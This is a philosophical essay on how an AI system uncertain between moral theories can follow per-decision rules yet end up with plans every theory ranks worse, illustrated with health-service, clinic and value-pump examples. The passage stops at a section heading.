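# Permissible Acts and Forbidden Plans: Sequential Choice for an AI Uncertain Which Moral Theory Is True

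## Moral uncertainty and decisions made in sequence

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what is right or good that would remain even for someone who knew all the ordinary facts. Suppose Alice has £20, enough for dinner at a pleasant restaurant or for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows these facts but is still unsure whether buying the dinner is wrong, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, use her case to introduce the question of how anyone should act while unsure which moral theory is true. Most answers are rules, usually stated for a single choice. An agent that makes many choices can follow such a rule correctly each time and still reach an outcome that it should have avoided according to every theory it takes seriously.

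In a simple example, an AI system runs a city's health service for several years and gives equal weight to two moral theories. The total-health theory says that what matters is the sum of health across the city, and the worst-off theory says that it is how the poorest district fares. The AI's rule is that it may do anything that is at least 50% likely to be permissible.

The AI first considers closing a small clinic in the poorest district and spending the savings at the main hospital. Closure is 1 point better than leaving things alone on the total-health theory and 3 points worse on the worst-off theory. The AI is half sure of a theory that favours closure, which is enough under its rule, so the clinic closes. The next year it considers sending ambulances to the poorest district first, however minor the call. This change is 1 point better on the worst-off theory and 3 points worse on the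 total-health theory, so it passes too. The AI has followed its rule both times, but on each theory the two decisions together are 2 points worse than doing neither.

### The basic terms

In this literature, a moral theory is a view about which options an agent may take in any choice, and often about how good each option is. Credence is degree of belief, from 0 to 1; the health-service AI has a credence of 0.5 in each theory. MacAskill and his co-authors call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness. Some theories only rank options by choiceworthiness. Others also determine how large the gaps between options are, so that one gap can be three times as large as another. The points in the health-service case measure gaps that can be compared within a theory, but the size of a single point is arbitrary, like the size of a degree of temperature.

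We can't yet tell whether 1 point on the total-health theory matters more or less than 3 points on the worst-off theory. That would take an intertheoretic comparison, which compares the size of a moral difference on one theory with the size of one on another. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, likens the problem to currency exchange. Two currencies can have an exchange rate without a world currency, but moral theories rarely come with a rate, and the obvious guesses go wrong. For example, total utilitarianism counts the sum of well-being, while average utilitarianism counts well-being per person. If one unit of average well-being is treated as equal to one unit of the total, the average view will count for almost nothing in most choices, because a single act barely changes the average of a large population.

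Some philosophers think that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on the agent's beliefs about them, so there is no separate question of how to act under moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this view externalism. Brian Weatherson argues that being guided by one's moral beliefs shows a fetish for rightness as such, in place of concern for the things that matter. Elizabeth Harman argues that if what we ought to do depended on our moral beliefs, ignorance of morality would be an excuse, and she thinks it isn't. The usual reply is that nobody can look up the true principles, and people still need some way to decide. This reply seems at least as strong for a machine, since its designers can't look them up either and must still build in some way of choosing.

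### Rules for acting under moral uncertainty

Catholic theologians disagreed about such rules in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, permissive Jesuits held that one may act if the principle allowing the act is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it, while strict Jansenists held that one should avoid anything with even a small probability of being wrong. The rules now under discussion include later versions of both positions.

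- My Favourite Theory: do what the single most credible theory permits, and disregard the others.
- My Favourite Option: choose the option most likely to be right, adding up the credences of all the theories that permit it.
- A credence threshold: an option is allowed if the probability that it is permissible reaches a set level. The health-service AI uses one half, which is roughly the Jesuit position.
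- Unanimity: an option is allowed only if every theory with positive credence permits it. The Jansenists came close to this, and its weakness is that sometimes no option qualifies.
- Maximising expected choiceworthiness: multiply an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest sum. This needs an exchange rate between theories.
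- Range normalisation: stretch or shrink each theory's scale until the distance from its best option to its worst is the same for all theories, then take the weighted average. Ted Lockhart, whose book of 2000 revived the subject, did this afresh for each choice.
- Variance normalisation: do the same with the variance, a measure of how widely a theory's scores spread, taken over all possible options and not only those at hand.
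- Borda scores: give an option one point from each theory for every rival it beats, weight the points by credence, and add. The method comes from voting and needs only rankings.

The clinic example shows how they differ. Whether the clinic closes depends on the exchange rate between the two theories' points. If a point is worth the same on both theories, closing has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1, so the clinic stays open. If a total-health point is worth four of the other theory's points, the expected choiceworthiness is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the clinic closes.

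If we drop the rate and raise the credence in the total-health theory to 0.51, My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, Borda scores and Lockhart's range normalisation all recommend closing the clinic, whether the loss is 3 points or 300 on the worst-off theory. They also recommend against the ambulance change, so this pair of decisions doesn't expose a flaw in them, though other sequences do.

MacAskill and colleagues allow a rule's options to be either single acts or whole plans of action. The distinction makes no difference for a single decision, but it can change the verdict for a series of decisions, and a diagram is needed to show how.

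### Decision trees and plans

A decision tree shows a series of choices as branching paths. By convention, a square marks a choice point, where the agent picks a branch, and a circle marks a chance point, where events outside the agent's control determine the branch. Gustafsson defines a plan as a specification of what to choose at every choice point that the agent can reach while following that specification. A plan therefore covers contingencies that may never arise, but it need not specify choices on branches that the agent can't reach by following it.

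In a slightly altered version of the health-service case, the AI first decides whether to close the clinic. There is then a one-half probability, whichever theory is true, of a hard winter that strains the ambulances. If the winter is hard, the AI also decides whether to send them to the poorest district first; otherwise it has no further decision to make. The tree has three choice points (the clinic decision, plus an ambulance decision on each side of it) and four plans. The table gives each plan's expected value on each theory, compared with changing nothing.

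| Plan | Total-health theory | Worst-off theory |
|---|---|---|
| Close the clinic; in a hard winter, change the ambulance order | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Close the clinic; leave the ambulances alone | 1 | −3 |
| Keep the clinic; in a hard winter, change the ambulance order | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep the clinic; leave the ambulances alone | 0 | 0 |

For example, the top left figure is the 1 point gained by closure minus half of the 3 points lost if the winter is hard (1 − 1.5 = −0.5). Each column is calculated as if one theory were true, so no figure depends on an exchange rate.

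If the AI applies its threshold rule to each act separately, it may close the clinic and, if the hard winter comes, change the ambulance order. Both theories rank this plan, shown in the top row, below the one in the bottom row. Suppose instead that the AI applies the same threshold to the four plans, and that each theory permits only the plan it ranks best. The total-health theory then permits only closing the clinic and leaving the ambulances alone, and the worst-off theory permits only keeping the clinic open and changing the ambulance order. Each of these two plans has a one-half probability of being permissible, so both pass. The top-row plan has no chance of being permissible, so it fails. Oddly, the plan of changing nothing also fails, because each theory ranks another plan higher, even though both rank it above the top-row plan. Applying the threshold to whole plans rules out the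 top-row plan, but the threshold is still not a good guide to choosing among plans.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if an agent choosing directly between whole plans could rationally choose it. Whether an agent can carry out that plan by choosing rationally at each step is a separate question. The answer depends partly on whether the agent considers only its current choice, forecasts its later choices, or commits to a plan and sticks to it.

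### Morality as a goal for AI

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "moral rightness" as one possible goal for a superintelligent system. Engineers would give the system the goal of doing what is morally right and rely on its intellect to work out what that is. KatjaGrace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, a summary for an online reading group, points out that this goal is empty unless there are objective moral truths, though the AI could check for them and do something else if it found none. Bostrom suggested that it could then shut down or switch to humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would wish if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be.

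Under Bostrom's moral permissibility proposal, the AI chooses from among the morally permissible actions one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. This leaves plenty of room for human wishes if morality is a handful of constraints, but almost none if the only permissible action is the one that yields the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. In that case, the AI might convert the accessible universe into matter arranged to produce pleasure, killing everyone in the process. Bostrom was inclined to set aside the Milky Way for people and let the other hundred billion galaxies be used for pleasure, since this would reduce total pleasure by only a tiny fraction. Olle Häggström, quoted by KatjaGrace, answered that it is a mistake to call the loss small, because the decision affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings in place of 10⁴⁵ happier ones. Bostrom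 and Häggström disagree partly because Bostrom assessed the exemption as a share of the whole future, while Häggström assessed it as a choice on its own.

Bostrom discussed what happens when the AI doesn't know which actions are permissible, mostly in endnotes. He wrote that the sacrifice the permissibility goal would require depends, strictly speaking, on the AI's probability distribution over ethical theories. He rejected two simple rules, acting on the most probable theory and doing what is most probably right. He said that some way of trading probability against degree of wrongness seems necessary, but he did not choose one. His sketch of an AI that learns its values does contain an averaging rule. He pictures a barge pulled by several tugboats, one for each hypothesis about the right values, each with engine power in proportion to that hypothesis's probability. But he conceded that this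 works only if the hypotheses can be compared and averaged, which is often a problem for moral theories.

Bostrom worded both proposals in terms of actions, and he noted that "action" is imprecise when applied to a machine. It could mean a motor command, such as a pulse down one output channel, or something larger, such as keeping a camera on a face. Running a health service for a year would be a still larger action.

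People still disagree about which moral standards an AI should meet. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI can follow a respectable moral theory and still be dangerous, and that safety should take priority when the risk of catastrophe is great enough. He gives as one reason that nobody will soon be nearly certain that the AI has the right principles and applies them correctly. His definition of a morally aligned AI requires heuristics that can rate any prospective behaviour in any context, so it again tests one behaviour at a time.

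The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, is much more willing to trust AIs with moral decisions. The essay argues that once AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested, people should leave most high-stakes decisions to them, and that the AIs should follow the true moral theory if there is one and a reasonable compromise among theories if there isn't. The compromise would resemble a parliament. If half of humanity, after ideal reflection, would hold that more total welfare is always better, that view would get half the seats. Bentham's Bulldog also wants the AIs to revise their values in response to argument, so an AI's credences in moral theories might well change between its first decision and its last.

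Any of these targets would govern very many decisions. A person who makes one hard moral choice, defensible on its own, may never face a second that combines with it to make a bad pair. An AI that runs a service for years probably will, repeatedly. After a hundred pairs like the clinic and the ambulances, the health service would be 200 points worse off, by both theories' scores, than if the AI had left everything alone. An auditor who checked each decision separately against the AI's rule would find nothing wrong.

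AI developers already think about decisions in bulk in at least one respect. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should think and act, relies mostly on holistic judgment, but it also notes that many people with different aims send Claude the same message, so a reply is more like a policy than an individual choice. Some requests may call for refusal even if only one sender in a million could do harm with the answer. This approach groups many instances of one decision, but the clinic and the ambulances are two different decisions, a year apart. The AI's rule could permit its policy on each, and the AI could still end up with the pair.

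## Three ways a plan can be forbidden by every theory

Every theory can forbid a sensible plan, so a rule is not refuted just because it leads to a plan that every theory forbids. Both theories forbid the foolish plan of closing the clinic and changing the ambulance order. In the hard-winter version of the case, the better plan is to change nothing, but both theories forbid that too, because each ranks a different plan first.

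"Every theory forbids this plan" can mean at least three things, where the theories are those in which the agent has some credence.

- The plan is flawed on every theory: each theory finds at least one wrong act in it.
- The plan is best on no theory: each theory ranks some available plan above it, but perhaps a different plan for each theory.
- The plan is dominated: there is one available plan that every theory ranks above it.

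V_T(p) is the expected choiceworthiness of plan p if theory T is true. A plan p is best on no theory if, for every T, there is a plan q such that V_T(q) > V_T(p). It is dominated if there is a plan q such that, for every T, V_T(q) > V_T(p). Dominance is the stricter condition, because the same q must be better than p on every theory, whereas the first definition allows a different q for each. So every dominated plan is best on no theory, but a plan can be best on no theory without being dominated, as the plan of changing nothing shows.

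Inferring that a theory forbids a plan because it ranks the plan below another assumes that the theory is maximising, meaning that it permits an option only if no available option is more choiceworthy. MacAskill and colleagues mostly use this standard of permissibility. A theory that allows for going beyond one's duty can rank one plan above another and permit both. If all the AI's theories were like that, they might all permit a dominated plan, though picking it would still be strange.

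When decisions don't affect one another, a plan is flawed on every maximising theory exactly when it is best on none. When they do, either can be true without the other. Suppose the health service could buy a vaccine freezer and a stock of vaccine, each useless without the other, but buys neither. On a theory where each purchase is assessed with the other held fixed, neither decision is wrong, although buying both ranks higher. And if a theory allows for real dilemmas, such as two solemn promises that can't both be kept, even its best plan may contain a wrong act.

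### A compromise that every theory forbids

Suppose an AI has equal credence in two maximising theories and must make a single choice among three options. Option a scores 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option b scores 0 and 10, and option c scores 9 and 9. The first theory forbids c because a is better, and the second forbids it because b is better, so c is certain to be wrong. Yet no option beats c on both theories, and c looks like the obvious choice because it scores only 1 point below the best option on either theory.

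The case for c doesn't depend much on the exchange rate. If a point on the first theory is worth k points on the second, the expected choiceworthiness is 5k for a, 5 for b, and 4.5k + 4.5 for c. Option c has the highest value for any k between 1/9 and 9. Someone who can't estimate the rate, but doubts that it is as lopsided as nine to one, can still choose c.

If we add an option d that scores 8 and 8, neither c nor d is best on any theory, but only d is dominated. Tossing a fair coin between a and b is also dominated. The toss gives the agent an even chance of getting the option that the true theory ranks first, while choosing c gives it no chance. But the toss has an expected score of only 5 on each theory, so both theories rank it below c.

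Ordinary factual uncertainty produces the same pattern. In a 1991 case by Frank Jackson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a physician named Jill is treating John for a minor skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of the other two drugs, one will cure him and one will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. The encyclopedia gives a cure a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, so each risky drug has an expected utility of 0 and the safe drug has 90. Jill should prescribe the safe drug, although she knows it isn't the best treatment.

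In each state of the world, some drug would do better than the safe one, but it is a different drug in each. Suppose there were also a fourth drug that was sure to do slightly better than the safe one. Prescribing the safe one would then be a mistake, and Jill could see this without knowing which of the risky drugs was lethal.

MacAskill and colleagues give a moral version of Jackson's case. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. Giving Anne the whole vial would leave her with a welfare of 50, giving it all to Charlotte would leave Charlotte with 100, and splitting it would leave each with 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a person's. If it counts for nothing, the three options are worth 50, 0 and 49. If it counts fully, they are worth 50, 100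 and 98. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong either way, but it is the only option that doesn't risk something much worse, so they conclude that Susan ought to split it. They add that this conclusion gives her no reason to revise her credence in either view. That suggests to them that the "ought" here is not the one that moral theories supply, since on both views she ought not to split the vial.

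They also describe a two-step case in which Susan could first pay $5 for a letter from her future self, explaining what she has come to think about chimpanzees after long reflection, and then act on it. On either theory, this plan is worse than keeping the $5 and giving the drug straight to the patient whom that theory favours, yet paying for the letter seems plainly right.

### Six decisions one way and four the other

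Suppose the health-service AI must place ten new buildings, one at a time, each either in the middle of the city or in the poorest district. The total-health theory always favours the middle, and the worst-off theory always favours the poorest district. The AI has a credence of 0.6 in the total-health theory and 0.4 in the worst-off theory, so it puts six buildings in the middle and four in the poorest district. This guarantees that it makes wrong decisions, four if the total-health theory is true and six if the worst-off theory is true. If it had put all ten in the middle, it would have had a 0.6 chance of making no wrong decisions and a 0.4 chance of making ten.

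The split is flawed on both theories and best on neither, but it isn't dominated if all ten decisions matter equally. Moving another building to the middle is better on the total-health theory and worse on the worst-off theory, and moving one the other way has the opposite effect.

It is less clear whether the split is a good idea. The expected number of wrong decisions is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8, against 0.4 × 10 = 4 for following the total-health theory throughout, so an AI that only wanted to minimize this number would not split. But splitting improves the worst case from ten wrong decisions to six, which could be worth a lot if the wrongs compound. Passing over the same district ten times may be much more than twice as bad as passing over it five times. If badness grows with the square of the number of wrong decisions, the split has an expected badness of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24, against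 0.4 × 100 = 40 for following the total-health theory throughout. The split can therefore be a fair hedge if a wrong decision is equally bad on either theory, a kind of exchange rate that both calculations assume.

It becomes a fault when the decisions differ in importance and the AI divides them badly. Suppose five of the buildings are surgical units, whose location is worth 3 points on the total-health theory and 1 on the worst-off theory. The other five are walk-in clinics, whose location is worth 1 point on the total-health theory and 3 on the worst-off theory. The table shows two ways of splitting the ten buildings, with the points each split earns under each theory for the decisions that are right under that theory.

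| Split | Total-health theory | Worst-off theory |
|---|---|---|
| Middle: five surgical units and one walk-in clinic. Poorest district: four walk-in clinics | 16 | 12 |
| Middle: one surgical unit and five walk-in clinics. Poorest district: four surgical units | 8 | 4 |

Each split contains four wrong decisions on the total-health theory and six on the worst-off theory, so an auditor who only counted wrong acts couldn't tell them apart. But the split in the bottom row is dominated, and the AI can fix it without an exchange rate between the theories. Each time it moves a surgical unit to the middle and a walk-in clinic to the poorest district, it gains 2 points on both theories. The original health service made the same mistake. It followed the total-health theory on the clinic and the worst-off theory on the ambulances, when under each theory the other decision mattered more.

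Alternating between theories can look absurd at first sight. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who divides his credence equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view and may follow either when they tie. On Wednesday he tries to sabotage an abortion clinic, as the pro-life view permits, and on Thursday he punishes himself for it, as the pro-choice view permits. If the pro-life view permits the sabotage without favouring it, both views rank doing neither above doing both, so John's plan is dominated. If the pro-life view requires the sabotage, he may just be hedging badly. In 2014, when they still defended My Favourite Theory, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed that when theories tie, you should not follow one that you have violated more recently than its rival. After Wednesday, John would have to stay with the pro-life view. This rule prevents the absurd sequence,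 but it also rules out every fair split between two tied theories.

### Whether certain wrongdoing matters in itself

Even the better six-to-four split guarantees wrong acts, which might count against it. We can test whether that guarantee matters in itself by returning to the case of ten equally important decisions and comparing the split with a lottery that has a 0.6 chance of putting all ten buildings in the middle and a 0.4 chance of putting all ten in the poorest district. The two have the same expected scores, 6 on the total-health theory and 4 on the worst-off theory, but the lottery leaves a chance of doing nothing wrong. Anyone who prefers the lottery for that reason objects to the certainty of wrongdoing in itself.

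The best-developed argument for caring comes from the idea of a conscientious person, who, according to Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), never deliberately does what they believe to be wrong overall. Zimmerman argues that since a conscientious Jill would prescribe the safe drug, prescribing it can't be wrong, even though it isn't the best treatment. Zimmerman infers that people ought to do whatever has the greatest expectable value given their evidence, and allows for uncertainty about values as well as facts. On this view, option c, the compromise that both theories forbid, may not be wrong.

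MacAskill and colleagues accept that Susan's compromise is wrong at the level of moral theories, and weaken the principle instead. They think a conscientious person doesn't choose an act they believe is wrong over one they believe is right. Susan can't break this principle, because she doesn't believe any option is right. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, suggests a similar reply for people who think that obligation depends on the actual facts. A conscientious agent normally avoids known wrongs, but only because it can usually find an option it knows is permissible. The chapter *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* adds that a conscientious person's concern not to act wrongly comes in degrees and depends on how wrong each option is. This fits Susan's case well, since she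 accepts a small wrong to avoid the risk of a large one.

Smith (2011) raises two further objections in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*. Suppose Jill's evidence makes it 0.9998 likely that people ought to do what is actually best, and therefore that prescribing the safe drug is wrong. She should still prescribe it, even if the figure rises to 0.99998. Smith can't see what would justify changing the verdict when the last trace of doubt disappears, and it is hard to see why that trace should matter so much.

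Smith also applies the argument to Zimmerman's own view. Harry, a physician, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or use one of two treatments. He can't estimate probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing doesn't have the greatest expectable value. The worst outcome has a value of −30 if he does nothing, and −110 or −160 if he treats the patient, depending on the treatment. Smith finds it credible that a conscientious Harry should do nothing, although Harry knows this is wrong by Zimmerman's standard. If so, Zimmerman's standard fails for the reason that was supposed to rule out its rival. The same problem could arise for any standard that is sometimes too hard to apply.

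Over a long series of decisions, it is also very hard to avoid a plan that is certain to include some wrongdoing. In the six-to-four split, no single decision is certain to be wrong, since the chance of error is at most 0.6. Only the series as a whole is sure to contain mistakes. Similarly, a large court system will almost inevitably imprison some innocent people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but few would conclude that it should never convict anyone.

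A strong aversion to wrongdoing can even produce dominated plans. MacAskill and colleagues report an unpublished argument by Gustafsson against the principle that a conscientious person never does what is almost certainly wrong when another option is almost certainly right. To illustrate, suppose there are 100 theories, each with a credence of 0.01, and 100 proposals. Each proposal is 1 point better than doing nothing on 99 of the theories and 100 points worse on the remaining one, which is different for each proposal. Every proposal is 99% likely to be right, so the principle requires the agent to accept them all. The agent then gains 99 points and loses 100 on every theory, so it would have done better to accept none.

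Reluctance to do something certain to be wrong may still be a reasonable way to choose between plans that are not dominated, such as the split and the lottery, but it is a poor reason to condemn a rule.

### Dominance as the test

Gustafsson turns dominance into a requirement on how agents act. If every theory in which an agent has some credence gives one available plan a greater expectation than another, the agent should not follow the worse plan. Breaking this requirement is a fault because the agent can be certain of the mistake in advance. Even if it doesn't know which theory is right, it knows how the two plans compare within each theory. The requirement uses only those comparisons, so people who reject intertheoretic comparisons have no excuse for breaking it. A plan that no theory ranks best, but that no single alternative beats on every theory, is different because the agent knows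 something better was available but can't tell what, and may do far worse if it guesses.

Gustafsson calls this the weak version of the principle. A strong version also rules out a plan when another is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. MacAskill and colleagues defend a similar idea for single choices with the example of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. On the view she finds most plausible, animal welfare doesn't matter and the meals are morally equal, but she gives some credence to a view on which the risotto is better. Only the strong version implies that she should have the risotto. The strong version is plausible, but Gustafsson's objections to the rules rely only on the weak one, which is harder to dispute.

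The weak version also has limits. It can't choose between undominated plans, so an AI could pass the test by always following a theory in which it has a credence of 0.01. A single eccentric theory can also stop a plan from being dominated. If the health-service AI had a credence of one in a million in a theory that favoured both closing the clinic and changing the ambulance order, the bad pair would pass the test, though it would be hardly any better. Leading to dominated plans is therefore a definite fault in a rule, but a rule without that fault may still be bad.

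The fault is more serious when a rule requires a dominated plan than when it only permits one. The threshold of one half allowed the AI to close the clinic, but it also allowed the AI to keep the clinic open, because each option had an even chance of being permissible. An AI that foresaw the problem could therefore have avoided it without breaking the rule. If a rule requires every step of a dominated plan, even an AI that foresees the problem must either break the rule or accept a result that is worse on every theory.

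## Rules applied to one choice at a time

An agent can end up with a dominated plan without changing its mind about morality. In the cases below, the agent's credences stay the same throughout, so the problem must come from either the rule or the moral theories.

### Acting on any leading theory

My Favourite Theory is fairly safe while the same theory remains the most probable, because that theory permits every act the agent chooses. Problems arise when two theories tie as most probable. An obvious way to handle a tie is to allow anything that at least one of the tied theories permits.

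In their 2014 defence of My Favourite Theory, Gustafsson and Torpman use an example to explain why this fails. Someone divides their credence equally between a theory that accepts fur farming and one that condemns it. They start a mink farm on Monday, as the first theory permits, and free the minks on Tuesday, as the second permits. Under the first theory they have thrown away a business, and under the second they have caged animals that they could have left alone. Both theories rank doing neither above doing both, so the plan is dominated. John's sabotage and self-punishment could go wrong in the same way.

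The rule allows this but doesn't require it. A person who kept the farm going on Tuesday, or never opened it, would also be following the rule. My Favourite Option is worse in this respect because it can require every step of a dominated plan.

### My Favourite Option and the value pump

The argument against My Favourite Option is based on an older one about preferences, the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes developed in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates it with Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. Alex has a C and $100, and he will pay a dollar each time he can trade for a computer he prefers. He trades C for B, B for A, and A for C, and ends up with a C again and $97.

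The moral counterpart is a value pump, a series of choices, each approved by a rule, that ends in an outcome every theory ranks below one that was available. Alex gets into trouble because his own preferences are circular, but My Favourite Option can produce circular choices even when no theory's ranking is circular. Gustafsson and Torpman's example needs only three options and three theories, each with a credence of one third.

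| Theory | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| T2 | a2 | a3 | a1 |
| T3 | a3 | a1 | a2 |

T1 and T3 both rank a1 above a2, so a1 has a two-thirds chance of being right in a choice between the two. T1 and T2 both rank a2 above a3, and T2 and T3 both rank a3 above a1. The rule therefore recommends a1 over a2, a2 over a3, and a3 over a1.

To turn the circle into a pump, we need one more option, a1 minus. It is the same as a1 except for a small sacrifice, such as some wasted medicine. Every theory counts the sacrifice as a loss, but it is too small to change how the option compares with a2 or a3. Suppose the AI will get a1 if it does nothing, and three offers arrive in turn.

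1. The AI can switch from a1 to a3. T2 and T3 favour the switch, so it accepts.
2. It can switch from a3 to a2. T1 and T2 favour the switch, so it accepts.
3. It can switch from a2 to a1 minus. T1 and T3 favour the switch, so it accepts.

The AI ends up with a1 minus, which all three theories rank below a1, although it could have had a1 by refusing the first offer. The rule required each switch because refusing had only a one-third chance of being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a worse failure than the one Gustafsson later found in My Favourite Theory. That theory leads to plans that are worse in expectation, while the outcome here is certain to be worse.

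If the AI had chosen among all four options at once, it would have rejected a1 minus, which has no chance of being right. It could also have avoided the loss by looking ahead. If it had known about all three offers, it would have seen that moving to a2 leads to a1 minus, and it would have stopped at a3. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some versions of the money pump work even on people who correctly anticipate every trade.

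Demanding more than a two-thirds chance doesn't solve the problem either. Gustafsson points out that weaker forms of My Favourite Option also produce cycles, for the same reason that supermajority voting does, though less often. Suppose there are twenty equally credible theories and twenty options arranged in a ring. Every theory ranks the options in the same order around the ring, but each starts from a different option. Each option is then better than the next one in the ring according to nineteen of the twenty theories. An AI that switched only when it was 95% sure of an improvement could still accept twenty offers in a row and finish with a slightly worse version of the option it started with.

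### Credence thresholds

The health-service AI will do anything that is at least 50% likely to be permissible. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney argues that one half is the right threshold in simple cases. He does so after raising the concern that a threshold may look arbitrary, asking why an act with a 27% chance of being wrong should be fine when one with a 28% chance is forbidden.

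In Tarsney's example, someone in hospital on a strong painkiller promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house. They are unsure whether the promise is binding, and they have tickets to a big game at the same time. If the promise is binding, keeping it is better than any outcome without a binding promise, and breaking it is worse than any. If it isn't, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Suppose the chance that the promise is binding is one half. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a one-half chance of that. Each has a one-half chance of being worth at least 20, and only painting can be worth more. Painting is therefore at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, so the person ought to paint. If the chance that the promise is binding is below one half, the argument fails, because the game is then more likely than painting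 to be worth at least 20.

This is a good argument about a single choice, but it doesn't make thresholds safe for a series. Suppose an AI divides its credence equally among twenty theories, and each theory forbids exactly one of twenty acts, with no two forbidding the same one. Each act is 95% likely to be permissible, so all of them pass even a 95% threshold. But if the AI does all twenty, it is certain to have done something wrong.

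Suppose instead that one theory, with a credence of 5%, forbids all twenty acts, and that the other theories forbid none. Each act is still 95% likely to be permissible, but the chance that the AI does anything wrong is only 5%, however many of the acts it performs.

| Which theories forbid the acts | Risk for each act | Risk that the whole plan contains a wrong act |
|---|---|---|
| One 5% theory forbids all twenty | 5% | 5% |
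| The twenty moral questions are independent | 5% | 64% |
| Each of twenty theories forbids a different act | 5% | 100% |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.95²⁰. In general, the plan's risk is at least the largest risk for any one act and at most the sum of the separate risks, capped at 100%. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the theories' prohibitions overlap. A rule based only on the probability for each act cannot account for this overlap, so it must treat all three rows alike.

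A higher threshold only makes the example longer. For any threshold t below 1, take a number of equally credible theories, n, that is at least 1/(1 − t), and let each forbid a different act. Each act then has a probability of 1 − 1/n of being permissible, which is at least t, and doing all of them still guarantees a wrong. A threshold of 99% takes a hundred theories and a threshold of 99.9% takes a thousand. (A more general theorem about deciding issues separately covers this pattern.)

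Whether such a plan is also dominated depends on how the loss from the forbidden act compares with the gains from the others under each theory. In the earlier case of the hundred proposals, accepting them all was dominated because, under every theory, one proposal lost 100 points and the rest gained only 99 in total. Suppose that each of n theories counts the act it forbids as L points worse than leaving it undone, and each of the other n − 1 acts as g points better. Every theory then ranks doing nothing above doing everything when L is more than n − 1 times g. With the twenty acts, the threshold rule requires the whole plan however large L is, because leaving any one act undone has only a 5% chance of being right.

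If g is 1 and L is only 10, the twenty acts together score 19 − 10 = 9 on every theory. The AI would then be foolish to do nothing merely to avoid a wrong that was otherwise certain.

#### Adding up the risks

Philosophers first studied this problem for agents who are sure of their moral theory but unsure of the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in which two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. The agent's theory allows shooting a skier who is trying to kill people but not one who is oblivious.

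Suppose the agent may run up to a 5% risk of killing an innocent person, and each of two skiers independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. The agent may then shoot either skier, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 8%. If the limit applies only to separate shots, the agent may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, because a single shot that hit both would be one act with an 8% risk. That would be very odd, since the total risk is the same either way.

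The lesson applies beyond skiers. Lee-Stronach proves a result in *Morality, Uncertainty* about rules that judge each act by its own risk, whatever the alternatives. If such a rule allows some risks of breaking an absolute prohibition and forbids others, it can't always give the same verdict on a group of acts as on a morally equivalent single act. A defender of the rule could insist that only one level of description counts, but would then have to explain why two shots belong at a different level from one.

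Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, states a principle that threshold rules violate. If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where doing one act makes the other inappropriate. For example, a bomb-disposal officer might face a bomb that she can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but that would go off if she cut both. This is not a counterexample, because cutting the red wire is not appropriate if she also cuts the blue one. The twenty acts are different because each passes the threshold whatever the AI does about the others.

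The natural remedy is a risk budget, which limits the total risk an agent may run over time. Huemer objects that even if a court system convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, millions of trials would still take it far over budget. Giving each person a separate budget doesn't help much. With a 5% budget, a juror who had once convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence might have to demand 99% certainty of guilt in the next trial, while a new juror on the same case could convict at 95%.

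Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch propose limiting the risk to each potential victim instead of the total risk. Huemer replies with the case of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million innocent people in each. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy a city, since each resident's risk is only 10%.

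A budget for moral risk would also require the AI to combine risks correctly. If it simply added up twenty risks of 5%, it would conclude that it was certain to do wrong, even when a single theory with a 5% chance of being true accounted for all of them. To get the total right, it would have to track which theories forbid which acts, and it would then effectively be assessing plans.

### Unanimity and theories that don't add up

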